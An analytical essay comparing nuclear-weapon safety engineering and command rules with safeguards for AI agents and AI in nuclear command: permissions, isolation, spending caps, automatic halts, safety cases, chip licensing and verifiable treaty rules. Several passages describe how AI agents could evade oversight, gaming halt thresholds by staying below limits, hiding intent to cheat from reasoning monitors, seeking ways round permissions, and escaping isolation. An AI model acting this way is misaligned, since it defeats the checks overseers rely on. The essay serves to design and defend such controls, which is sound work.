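A president can wait because American submarines would probably survive an attack. An AI company that waits has no similar protection for its position. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training.

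One company's refusal to release a dangerous model also doesn't bind the others. Suppose five companies each develop a similar dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe and releasing it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. A president's refusal to launch is more effective because it stops every American missile.

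Shared rules could make it easier to wait. In late 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a threshold. Amodei had proposed legislation a few hours earlier. According to InfoCom, OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

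A threshold also needs a measurement. OpenAI suggests perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the actual first word, p₂ the probability it gave to the actual second word, and so on for n words. If the model gives each correct word a one-in-four chance, its perplexity is 4, and a better model scores lower. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that developers' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI calculates its published scores with its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and under such a rule each company would measure for itself whether it needed permission.

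### One approval for billions of actions

A launch order covers one plan with known weapons and targets, while approval of a model covers everything its users later ask it to do. Anthropic's own agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. If a model made a billion decisions a month for six months, and one in a million did harm, a single approval would have let through 6,000 harmful actions that nobody could have listed on the day of the decision.

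Narrow approvals are better, so it was sensible to give Astra's hacking abilities to a few testers first. An approval can also expire, so that a new model version, tool or group of users requires another decision. But a company that asks for approval at every small change will soon tire its reviewers, which is the problem it was trying to avoid.

In the nuclear command post, the decision that can be taken like a launch decision is whether to connect the AI's ranking to the officers' screens. A named official can spend months on that decision, require tests by people who did not build the system, and refuse the connection. But the official must decide again whenever the software changes.

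The company with 30,000 agents should have a senior manager decide when to switch the fleet on, when to move it to a new model and when to let it spend money. Those are perhaps a dozen decisions a year, few enough to examine properly, but they don't cover the refund policy or the $3 million of small orders.

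## Safeguards that need no human decision at the moment of action

The company's agents will act millions of times between one of those dozen decisions and the next, mostly while no person is deciding anything. Nuclear engineers faced the same problem with accidents. When a bomber breaks up in the air, no officer has time to make its bombs safe, so the bombs must be designed to be safe beforehand.

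### How a hydrogen bomb survives a crash

Early American nuclear bombs usually had their nuclear core in a separate container, and the crew inserted it shortly before use. The United States had more than 30 accidents and incidents with nuclear weapons from 1951 to 1960, but according to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, they posed no risk of a nuclear explosion because the core was kept separate. Weaver is an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

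In the late 1950s designers began sealing the core inside the weapon, which made it quicker to use and left it with few enough moving parts to be carried on a missile. Safety then depended on switches that kept electricity away from the detonators. Many of these switches closed when a small motor received 28 volts from the aircraft. A short circuit could supply the same voltage, and so could a bored crew member playing with the control. One of these switches was the last device that prevented an explosion in the 1961 North Carolina crash, and engineers later learned that other weapons had flown with the switch already on.

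Military spokesmen still described an accidental nuclear explosion as "essentially impossible". Sandia's engineers found in tests that circuit boards melted in fires and made new connections, and that a hard knock could force a switch closed. They filled a "burned board room" with the charred parts to show managers and Pentagon officials.

In 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. They replaced a confusing collection of estimates, some covering one weapon and others covering all weapons. Before a warhead receives the signal that prepares it for use, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident. An earlier study had suggested that the public would accept a chance of one in 125 a year for atomic bombs.

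Nobody could prove directly that a part met Walske's limits. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) estimates that doing so would require testing tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the weapons need. Testing can support a failure rate of one in 1,000, so a warhead has two strong links instead of one near-perfect switch. A strong link that receives the wrong pattern of signals locks itself permanently in the safe position.

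A long fire would eventually destroy both strong links. Designers therefore add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to fire and that melts well before the strong links fail. Wolfgang compares it to an ice cream bar next to a steel padlock. If a transport accident drops a power line on the warhead, the strong links block the current. If fuel then ignites, the weak link melts first and the weapon can't fire, even if the strong links fail later.

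This design doesn't require engineers to foresee every accident. In 1964 a bomber caught fire on an icy runway, exposing its bombs to extreme cold and then extreme heat, a combination nobody had planned for. Wolfgang concludes that designing for general principles is better than designing for a list of accidents.

Adoption was slow, partly because the armed forces worried that an extra safety device might stop a weapon from working when the president ordered its use. By 1990 only half of the American stockpile had the new design. None of the 32 American accidents that Wolfgang counts caused a nuclear explosion, but most happened before the design existed, so the laboratory tests are better evidence that it works than the accident record is.

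### Warheads stored apart from missiles

A government can get some of the benefit of the removable core by storing warheads away from its missiles. China did this with most of its warheads for decades, and outside analysts think Pakistan still does. Crews have to fetch and attach the warheads before a launch, which takes much longer than the roughly ten minutes the false alarms lasted. A mistaken leader or a rogue officer would also need the help of many more people.

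If warheads are stored separately from their missiles, an enemy might destroy the storage sites before the warheads can be used. Moving the warheads out during a crisis could also look like preparation for an attack. SIPRI has reported since 2024 that China may keep a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime, and that India, which used to store its warheads separately, may be starting to do the same. Missile submarines are another reason to keep warheads on missiles, since a submarine on patrol can't collect them from a depot.

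### Limits for AI agents

Denying an AI agent something that a harmful action requires, such as a password, is like keeping a warhead in a distant store. People set these restrictions in advance, as Eisenhower did when he limited his commanders' authority, and software applies them to every action without asking anyone.

**Narrow permissions** give an agent access only to what its job needs. An agent that answers customers might be allowed to read orders and pay refunds up to $200, but have no access to payroll. This protects the company whatever the agent intends. Narrow permissions would not have prevented the halving of the refund period, because each agent involved stayed within its job. Permissions also tend to widen, as they did for many users of Claude Code, because granting more access is the quickest way to end complaints about refusals.

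**Isolation** cuts an agent off from outside systems. It suits training and testing, but an agent that serves customers must be connected to them. It also fails if there is a way out that nobody knows about, as there was before the attack on Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by tightening network access and permissions across its research systems. OpenAI wrote in November that the attack showed why it should not rely on isolation alone. It now restricts what each model can do inside its test environment, runs that environment on a simulated computer separate from the real one, and cuts the group of machines off from the internet.

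**Caps on rate and scale** limit how much agents can do. A cap of $100 on each agent would have allowed all the small orders that added up to $3 million, but a cap of $50,000 a day on the whole fleet would have stopped them after the first 500. Reaching the cap has to block further actions automatically. In August 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because staff had installed new software incorrectly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, found that the firm had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not linked it to anything that would stop further orders. Knight's computers had also sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

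**Reversible actions** let people correct a mistake after it happens. An agent can move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, or try a change on 1% of customers first. But somebody has to notice the mistake, and undoing an action may not undo its effects. Withdrawing the faulty CrowdStrike update did not fix the computers that had already crashed. A customer who gave up on a refund may not come back when the company restores the old form.

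**Automatic halts** stop the agents when a measurement passes a threshold. They are the closest substitute for a person with a veto, and stock exchanges have the most experience with them.

### The flash crash and the trading halts that followed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down about 4% that day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. In a joint report that September, the SEC and the regulator of futures markets traced the crash to a mutual fund company that started selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m.

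The company's program did limit its speed, selling at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and resold them to each other within seconds, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours. An absolute cap, such as 500 contracts a minute, would have limited the program's selling however fast the other computers traded.

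At 2:45 and 28 seconds, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Many individual shares had no such protection. The exchanges had to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, including some at a penny and some at $100,000. A halt for the whole market had existed since the crash of 1987, but it required a fall of 10%, and prices began to recover just before falling that far.

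Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same contract, and economists still disagree about how much he or the mutual fund contributed to the crash. The pause did not require anyone to know the cause, which is its main advantage over a human decision made in the same five seconds. But this is only one event, and the selling might have stopped without it.

Regulators extended the idea in June 2010, when exchanges began pausing trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. Later rules block trades at prices too far from the share's recent average, and halt the whole market when it falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed after 15 minutes each time.

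Automatic trading halts have also caused trouble. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual securities almost 1,300 times. Many of these securities were funds that hold other shares, and the pauses made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and dropped them after four trading days. On the last of those days, the market fell far enough to end trading for the day less than half an hour after opening. One explanation is that investors who expected a halt rushed to sell before it took effect.

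An agent that can detect a threshold might respond similarly, by rushing its work or staying just below the limit. It is safer to measure results that the agent can't easily influence and doesn't see. In the refund example, the number of claims closed without payment would have been a good measure, while the average waiting time would have been a bad one.

A halt also works as a safeguard only if stopping is safe. Agents that process refunds can stop safely, but software that balances a power grid may not be able to, and halting it would have to transfer control to a simpler system.

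### Making silence mean stop

Some ways of stopping an AI agent depend on a person, who may be asleep. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff then take the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for checking a severe alert, the agent could keep working for an hour after the activity is detected.

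In September OpenAI proposed a stricter arrangement for training, in which the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert by a deadline. This makes an AI system somewhat like a missile, which stays where it is unless a person launches it. The pause works only if the monitor raises the alert and the agent can't interfere.

### What another layer adds

Every limit fails sometimes, so engineers use several. Suppose a harmful action has to get past three layers, such as a permission check, an isolated network and a monitor, and each layer fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time:

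0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that defeats every layer at once. The shared cause then occurs 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Each layer also has a 9% chance of failing for its own reasons, and the chance that all three do so is about 0.07%. Together:

0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 ≈ 0.011, or about 1.1%

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if one failure in ten is shared |
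|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

With shared failures, the three layers let through about eleven times as many harmful actions as the simple multiplication predicts. A fourth layer of the same kind would barely help, while halving the number of shared failures would cut the share of harmful actions that get through to about 0.6%. In nuclear weapons, too, if even one strong-link failure in 100 had a cause that defeated both switches, the chance of both failing would be about eleven in a million, well over Walske's limit. Weaver warns that true independence is harder to achieve in more complex systems.

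One outside event can disable several safeguards at once. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. For AI, a likely shared cause of failure is the model itself. OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its intention to cheat. If it doesn't, an automated monitor that reads its reasoning may miss the problem, and so may a person who reads the monitor's report. A cap on spending would still work, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

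### Safety cases

Somebody has to judge whether the layers of safeguards are good enough, and in several dangerous industries the operator does this by writing a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain required them of offshore oil operators after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

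In a safety case, the organisation that wants to run a system must show that it is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced AI should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release. For the AI in the nuclear command post, the main claim might be that its ranking does not make officers more likely to accept a false alarm. Supporting claims would be that the officers can still see the original sensor data, that they have time to read it, and that they reject planted false alarms as often as they did without the AI. Each claim needs its own evidence, so that a reader can see which is weakest.

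In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, gives the procedure:

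1. The training team writes the safety case, which covers how it discourages bad behaviour, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
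4. If a new problem undermines the case, such as a security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every run it affects.

This improves on the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI's leadership may overrule its advisers. A senior leader of each run would also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, so the public, or at least the company, could hold one person responsible. The dissenting report may be the most valuable part, because without it all the leaders would depend on the training team's document.

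OpenAI's proposal has clear gaps. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that it covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of models by staff or customers. Auditors would get enough access to check the safety case, but OpenAI did not propose that any outsider could veto a run. OpenAI wrote in November that it had introduced safety cases. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's later proposal for common limits would require developers to show at the first threshold that they can still monitor their models.

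Safety cases have failed before. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case that should have caught the danger. An official review in 2009 concluded that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" and had treated the document as paperwork. A developer racing its rivals has a strong motive to do the same. An AI model also changes during training, so a safety case that was sound in the first week may no longer apply by the sixth.

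Britain's AI Security Institute, whose tests of Astra contradicted OpenAI's, is working on common technical practices. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute hopes its work will inform later standards but is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

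### A numerical limit for AI in nuclear command

A safety case needs a standard for what counts as "acceptably safe". Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose borrowing one from the regulation of civil nuclear reactors. American regulators used to prescribe particular safety features. After a 1975 study estimated the chances of different accidents, and especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they moved towards setting a result and letting the operator choose how to achieve it. By 1986 the benchmark was that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. The regulator illustrates this approach with a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a cord or an automatic device.

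Saltini and Pan want nuclear-armed states to agree that AI should not raise the risk of nuclear use, and then to set a measurable limit, such as a chance of accidental launch below one in ten million a year. Analysts would check a system against the limit by drawing an event tree, which follows a fault through every safeguard that might stop it. Suppose the AI falsely reports an attack once a year. Backup systems miss one in 100 of these errors, officers miss one in 100 of those that get past the backups, and a president launches in response to one in 100 of those that get past the officers. The risk of accidental launch would be one in a million a year, ten times the proposed limit, so the state would have to change the system.

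This calculation treats the human decision as two layers, each with a failure rate, which is more accurate than treating it as a guarantee. If the officers see only the AI's ranking, they might miss nearly every error that the backup systems missed, and the total failure rate would rise to almost one in 10,000.

But the numbers would be hard to get. Showing a rate below one in ten million a year from experience alone would take about 30 million years without an accident, so the estimate has to come from multiplying the probabilities of individual failures. Reactor operators can count failures of pumps and valves. Nuclear commands can count false alarms and review how officers handled them, as the Senate did for 1979 and 1980, but nobody can measure how a president behaves when told that missiles are coming. Saltini and Pan concede that these methods handle human and organisational failures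 poorly, which is why reactor regulators kept some fixed rules and layers of backup.

They also argue that if the risk can't be quantified, the attempt to do so will have shown that promises of human control are inadequate. That goes too far, since a failed attempt would show only that nobody knows how well human control works. But a government that can't estimate the risk has no grounds for saying that AI leaves it unchanged.

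*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, applies a looser version of the same idea to AI in general. Government agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels, with required safeguards for each, as the US Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would work inside the AI companies. Hazard levels need much less precise numbers than a limit of one in ten million, so regulators could adopt them sooner.

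### Permissive action links for AI

A coded lock on an AI system would prevent unauthorised use, as the locks on nuclear weapons do. The most developed version puts the lock in the computer chip. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described "offline licensing", in which a chip would do a set amount of processing for each licence and then stop until its owner obtained another one. The chip would therefore stop if the authority that issues licences did nothing.

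The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks. Soldiers guard a warhead and its lock, while the owner of a chip might have years alone with it to break the protection. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run them on older chips that have no lock. A licence controls how much computing happens, so it can't block a licensed agent's harmful actions while allowing its useful ones. If a licence office is slow, operators will press for licences that last for years, the same temptation that Blair describes in his story about the eight zeros.

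A lock is more useful for a particular ability or connection that people rarely need, such as a link between an AI system and a power station's controls. The system can do its normal work while the link is locked.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Failure it covers | What it assumes about the system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak links | Accidental explosion | The weapon is passive and the links fail independently | Strong laboratory tests |
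| Warheads stored separately | Hasty or unauthorised launch | The state can afford to respond slowly | Decades of practice, now eroding |
| Narrow permissions | Actions outside an agent's job | The agent can't obtain more access | Good against ordinary faults, weaker against agents that look for ways round |
| Isolation | Harm to outsiders | No unknown way out | Failed before the July 2026 attack |
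| Caps on rate and scale | Small actions that add up | The cap is absolute, counts the total and blocks the next action | Knight's unconnected limit and the 9% rule show how caps fail |
| Reversible actions | Mistakes that someone notices | Someone checks before the effects spread | Works for files, poorly for crashed computers |
| Automatic halts | Failures that spread quickly | Stopping is safe and the agent can't game the threshold | Worked in 2010 and 2020, failed in China in 2016 |
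| Safety case | Risks nobody examined before starting | The system stays as described | Mixed, with the Nimrod as a warning |
| Numerical risk limit | A total risk that is too high | Someone can estimate each failure rate | Long use for reactors, untried for AI in nuclear command |
| Chip licence | Unauthorised use | Nobody can break or avoid the lock | Design studies |

None of the measures for AI agents in the table requires knowing an agent's aims, but several fail if the agent works against them. Permissions, caps and halts therefore need to run on systems the agent can't change.

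The most useful safeguards in the nuclear command post are a separate display of the original sensor data and a safety case that tests whether officers still catch false alarms. A numerical limit would be worth trying, mainly because setting it would force the command to estimate how often officers catch the AI's errors.

The company with 30,000 agents should cap the fleet's total spending, restrict each agent's access, and halt changes to the refund system when the number of unpaid claims jumps. Those limits would have stopped most of the $3 million in orders and probably caught the refund policy within days, but they would not have caught a harm that nobody thought to measure.

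## Writing a human-control rule that states can check

A nuclear-armed state is unlikely to show its rivals the kind of safety case that a company can show an auditor. States can therefore hold each other only to rules that each can check without seeing the other's secrets. Su and Chernavskikh (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, suggested that governments work out how much human control they require and set red lines for AI in nuclear systems. Governments have not agreed on either.

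### What the promises leave open

Britain, France and the United States promised human involvement in all actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision, but they did not list the actions. Lin points out that officials who write reports about nuclear weapons almost certainly use autocomplete. That is AI in nuclear command, and nobody objects to it. Other programs might predict which missile parts will fail, plan a cruise missile's route, merge sensor data or suggest responses to a commander. General Shanahan writes in the Arms Control Association article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and that many non-nuclear systems feed into them.

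Governments also use the same term for different things. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report, that in China "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software for the technical systems. The American definition also includes the infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning and directing forces. If both countries promised human control over nuclear command, control and communications, the American promise would cover early-warning satellites, but the Chinese one might not.

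No promise to keep a human in control of nuclear launches specifies what that person must know. States have been more specific in talks on autonomous weapons. A 2024 UN report summarises their view that an operator needs enough information about the weapon and the situation, and must be able to limit the weapon's targets and where and how long it operates, change its mission, and switch it off.

No promise sets a minimum time for the human decision, either. In May 2025 India fired cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. According to Su and colleagues, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

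These gaps matter because AI can influence a decision without making it. Shanahan (2026) argued in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" rather than from giving it authority over the weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that commanders under pressure may have to choose from a list of responses that an algorithm generated.

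Bessent's phrase "major military action" is even vaguer. Defining it by size alone would miss some dangerous attacks, as one of Lin's scenarios shows. Suppose an AI has authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. The attack might kill nobody, but if the same satellites serve nuclear forces, the victim could take it for the start of a nuclear war. Melanie Sisson's proposal that only humans may start certain cyberattacks defines those attacks by target. A list of targets is easier to apply because the victim knows what the attacker hit, but it would miss a large attack on anything not listed. A good definition therefore probably needs both a list and a size threshold.

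### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Su and colleagues propose the most measures. They want an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which might also have to cover vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise call its system conventional. They also want standards for testing AI in nuclear systems, national declarations on how each state uses it, and hotlines for AI incidents. For encounters between forces, they suggest copying the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies set rules to prevent dangerous incidents at sea.

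In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, concentrates on the launch process. He wants AI that assists early warning to stay physically disconnected from launch authority. He would also forbid AI-assisted software from selecting nuclear targets, either in war plans or during a war, and would have nuclear-armed states report regularly on their use of AI to a standing group of government experts.

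Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) pairs Sisson with Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Besides the hotline, Jiang proposes that AI must never decide independently to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. The Straits Times reports that he also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy.

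Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, is more modest. She examines the September 2026 agreement between Trump and Xi, which by the American account set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. She judges these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and become more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control, because neither comes with enforcement or verification. Such measures would not slow either country's AI development, so an American government that fears restraints can accept them more easily.

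Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, has started a project to find measures that Beijing and different American leaders might accept. Its most useful idea so far concerns standards for testing military AI, which are already partly public because much of that AI comes from private companies. An agreement can refer to a public standard more easily than to a secret weapons programme.

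*AI and Nuclear Command*, a November 2026 feature in *Arms Control Today*, argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. At a September event on mitigating the risks of AI in nuclear operations, Shanahan said he hoped Trump and Xi would begin turning the 2024 principle into concrete measures.

| Proposal | Who made it | What another state could observe |
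|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous nuclear weapons | Su and colleagues | The vehicles and their tests, but not whether a person still controls them |
| Warning AI disconnected from launch authority | Kimball | The equipment, if the owner allows a visit |
| No AI in choosing nuclear targets | Kimball | Almost nothing |
| Only humans start cyberattacks on nuclear command | Sisson | The attack, but not who or what started it |
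| Conduct rules for AI-enabled forces | Su and colleagues | Any breach, because the other side's crews are there |
| Incident channel | Jiang, and the US–China agreement of September 2026 | Whether a report arrives for an incident the victim has found |
| Public testing standards | Perry World House | The standard, and any results the owner publishes |

### Why missiles are easier to check

Kimball also proposes that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty freeze their numbers of long-range launchers. By his figures, the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, and China has about 550, including empty silos. Other states could check such a freeze largely with their own satellites, because silos take a long time to build and don't move.

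Satellites cannot show whether a launch program waits for an officer's approval, because a program that waits and one that doesn't may differ by a single setting, and the building looks the same either way. Outsiders are still unsure what state Russia's Perimeter system is in, about forty years after it entered service.

Inspections would help less than they do for missiles. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year before it expired in February 2026. Suppose a state skips the human step on one day in ten, and inspectors make 18 visits on random days without warning. The chance that at least one visit falls on such a day is

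1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

But inspectors have to announce themselves, at least at the gate, and an operator can restore a setting in seconds, so inspectors would have almost no chance of catching the state.

Inspection would also expose secrets. To confirm that a person really decides, an inspector would have to trace how a warning becomes an order, and an enemy could use the same knowledge to block a real order or fake a warning. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued more generally in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the openness that lets a rival verify an agreement can also make a state easier to attack. Lin concludes that verification would remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections, and that states are therefore unlikely to agree on limits for AI in nuclear systems.

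### What states could check instead

Lin is probably right about any rule that depends on knowing what a program does. States could still agree on the equipment and procedures around the program, and on what each tells the other. A rule between two states, built from these proposals, might read:

1. No computer that assesses warnings has a link that can carry a launch order. A person carries the assessment from one system to the other.
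2. Before officers report an attack to the head of government, one of them compares the computer's assessment with data from two sensors that the computer has not processed.
3. No AI system starts an attack on the other state's nuclear command systems or warning satellites.
4. A state that learns its AI has entered the other's military networks or critical infrastructure reports it within 24 hours.
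5. Each state publishes its procedure for the first two points and demonstrates it to the other in an exercise every year.

The first point is the easiest to inspect, because visitors can physically check whether a cable is there. The owner could show them one command post, or a replica with the secret equipment removed. A replica proves little about the real posts, but a state that wanted to cheat would have to build and maintain a misleading one and keep its staff quiet.

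Exercises can show that officers know the procedure and can complete it in the time available, but not that they would follow it in a real crisis. The main value of exercises may be their effect on the military that runs them, since it has to keep the sensors and train people to use them if it must demonstrate a sensor check every year.

The fourth point partly checks itself. Suppose one state's AI breaks into the other's networks ten times in a year, and the state reports only five of the break-ins. If the victim finds 30% of all break-ins by itself, the chance that it catches at least one of the five hidden ones is

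1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

For this, the victim needs good monitoring of its own computers and some way to tell whose AI broke in, but no access to the other side's computers. The 24 hours start when a state learns of a break-in, because it may not know at first, as OpenAI did not in July. A state could lie about when it found out, but it would have to do so repeatedly.

A report must also reach the right people, which Norway's notice of its 1995 research rocket failed to do. Operators on the hotline between Washington and Moscow send each other test messages every hour. An AI incident channel could also send hourly test messages to the duty officers who would have to act on a report.

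States can check some facts about each other's forces instead of inspecting software. If a state stores its warheads away from its missiles, no program can launch them, however it is configured. Satellites can watch storage sites and the roads from them, though not perfectly. Giving up plans for prompt nuclear retaliation, as Kimball urges, would help in a similar way, because a leader who does not have to launch before the enemy's warheads land has time to judge the evidence.

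Outsiders visiting the nuclear command post could check whether the AI's ranking is connected to the launch system, but not whether the officers still read the sensor data. No foreign government would inspect the company with 30,000 agents, but its customers could ask for similar assurances, such as proof that the agents can't reach payment passwords and a deadline for reporting incidents.

### Objections to defining human control

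Russia accepts human control over weapons as an important constraint, but it does not accept undefined terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements. According to Su and colleagues, it has also said that talks on rules for AI are premature because states lack a common understanding.

Russia's criticism of the terms has merit, because "meaningful" doesn't specify what an officer must do. Britain and the United States also avoid fixed definitions. In the talks on autonomous weapons, Britain says human involvement will vary with the weapon and the circumstances, and the United States prefers the term "human judgement" to "human control".

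Drafters can answer this objection by leaving out the disputed words. The five points above use neither "meaningful" nor "control", and a government can accept or reject each as written. If Russia refused a rule about cables and notification deadlines, its objection would no longer be about definitions. Su and colleagues mention the suspicion that Russia mainly wants to keep a strategic advantage, and a specific draft would help test that suspicion.

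Where states do need shared words, they can begin by recording how each side uses them. The US and Chinese experts who meet through Brookings and Tsinghua University decided to write parallel American and Chinese glossaries of AI terms. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American one. It is not binding, but it makes it harder for two governments to sign the same sentence while meaning different things.

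Another objection is that AI changes so fast that any definition will soon be out of date. Perry World House replies that armed forces adopt technology slowly, so an agreement made now would apply to military systems that change over years rather than months. That is plausible for command posts but less so for cyber operations, where new models can be useful as soon as they appear.

Some governments without nuclear weapons object for the opposite reason. In 2023, a sentence on human control over nuclear use was removed from the American-led declaration on military AI after officials from these countries worried that it might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The 2025 UN resolution addressed this concern by demanding human control only until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.

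### Does the pledge cost anything?

Critics say a promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons is worth little because no state plans to let it. Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide on a launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined than other leaders to hand such decisions to anyone. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to order a launch. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that nuclear specialists used to ask why they should discuss AI when they had so many other problems.

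Lin's claim is a little too strong, since Lowther and McGiffin proposed an automated American system, and an automatic threat might be more believable than a human one. Su and colleagues point to Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is reportedly developing. A person would presumably order its release, but it is designed to travel on its own afterwards. Governments will find it easier to make a promise now, while they give up little by making it, than after a rival fields such weapons, when they could give up a lot.

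The critics are right that the pledge does not cover the uses of AI that armed forces want. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral to" its mission and helped to interpret vast streams of data, as Kimball reports. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses are a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence and office work. But intelligence analysis helps to inform a president. A rule that made officers compare an AI's warning with unprocessed sensor data would take money, staff and time, so accepting it would show more commitment than repeating the pledge.

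### The fear of a slower response

Military planners worry that requiring a human step will slow them down and that an enemy will use its machines to exploit the delay. The Pentagon says its AI tools are meant to provide "decision advantage", and Su and colleagues expect states to automate more because they want to respond at machine speed.

How hard a rule is to follow depends on geography. On Blair's timetable for a Russian attack, a two-minute comparison of sensor data would fit into the nine minutes before the president's briefing. Pakistan's 30 to 45 seconds are too short for that comparison, for any other human procedure, or for a sensible decision to use nuclear weapons, so the better rule for India and Pakistan is to wait until they know what has landed. Defences that only shoot down incoming missiles can stay automatic, because a mistake might destroy an airliner but would not start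 a nuclear war.

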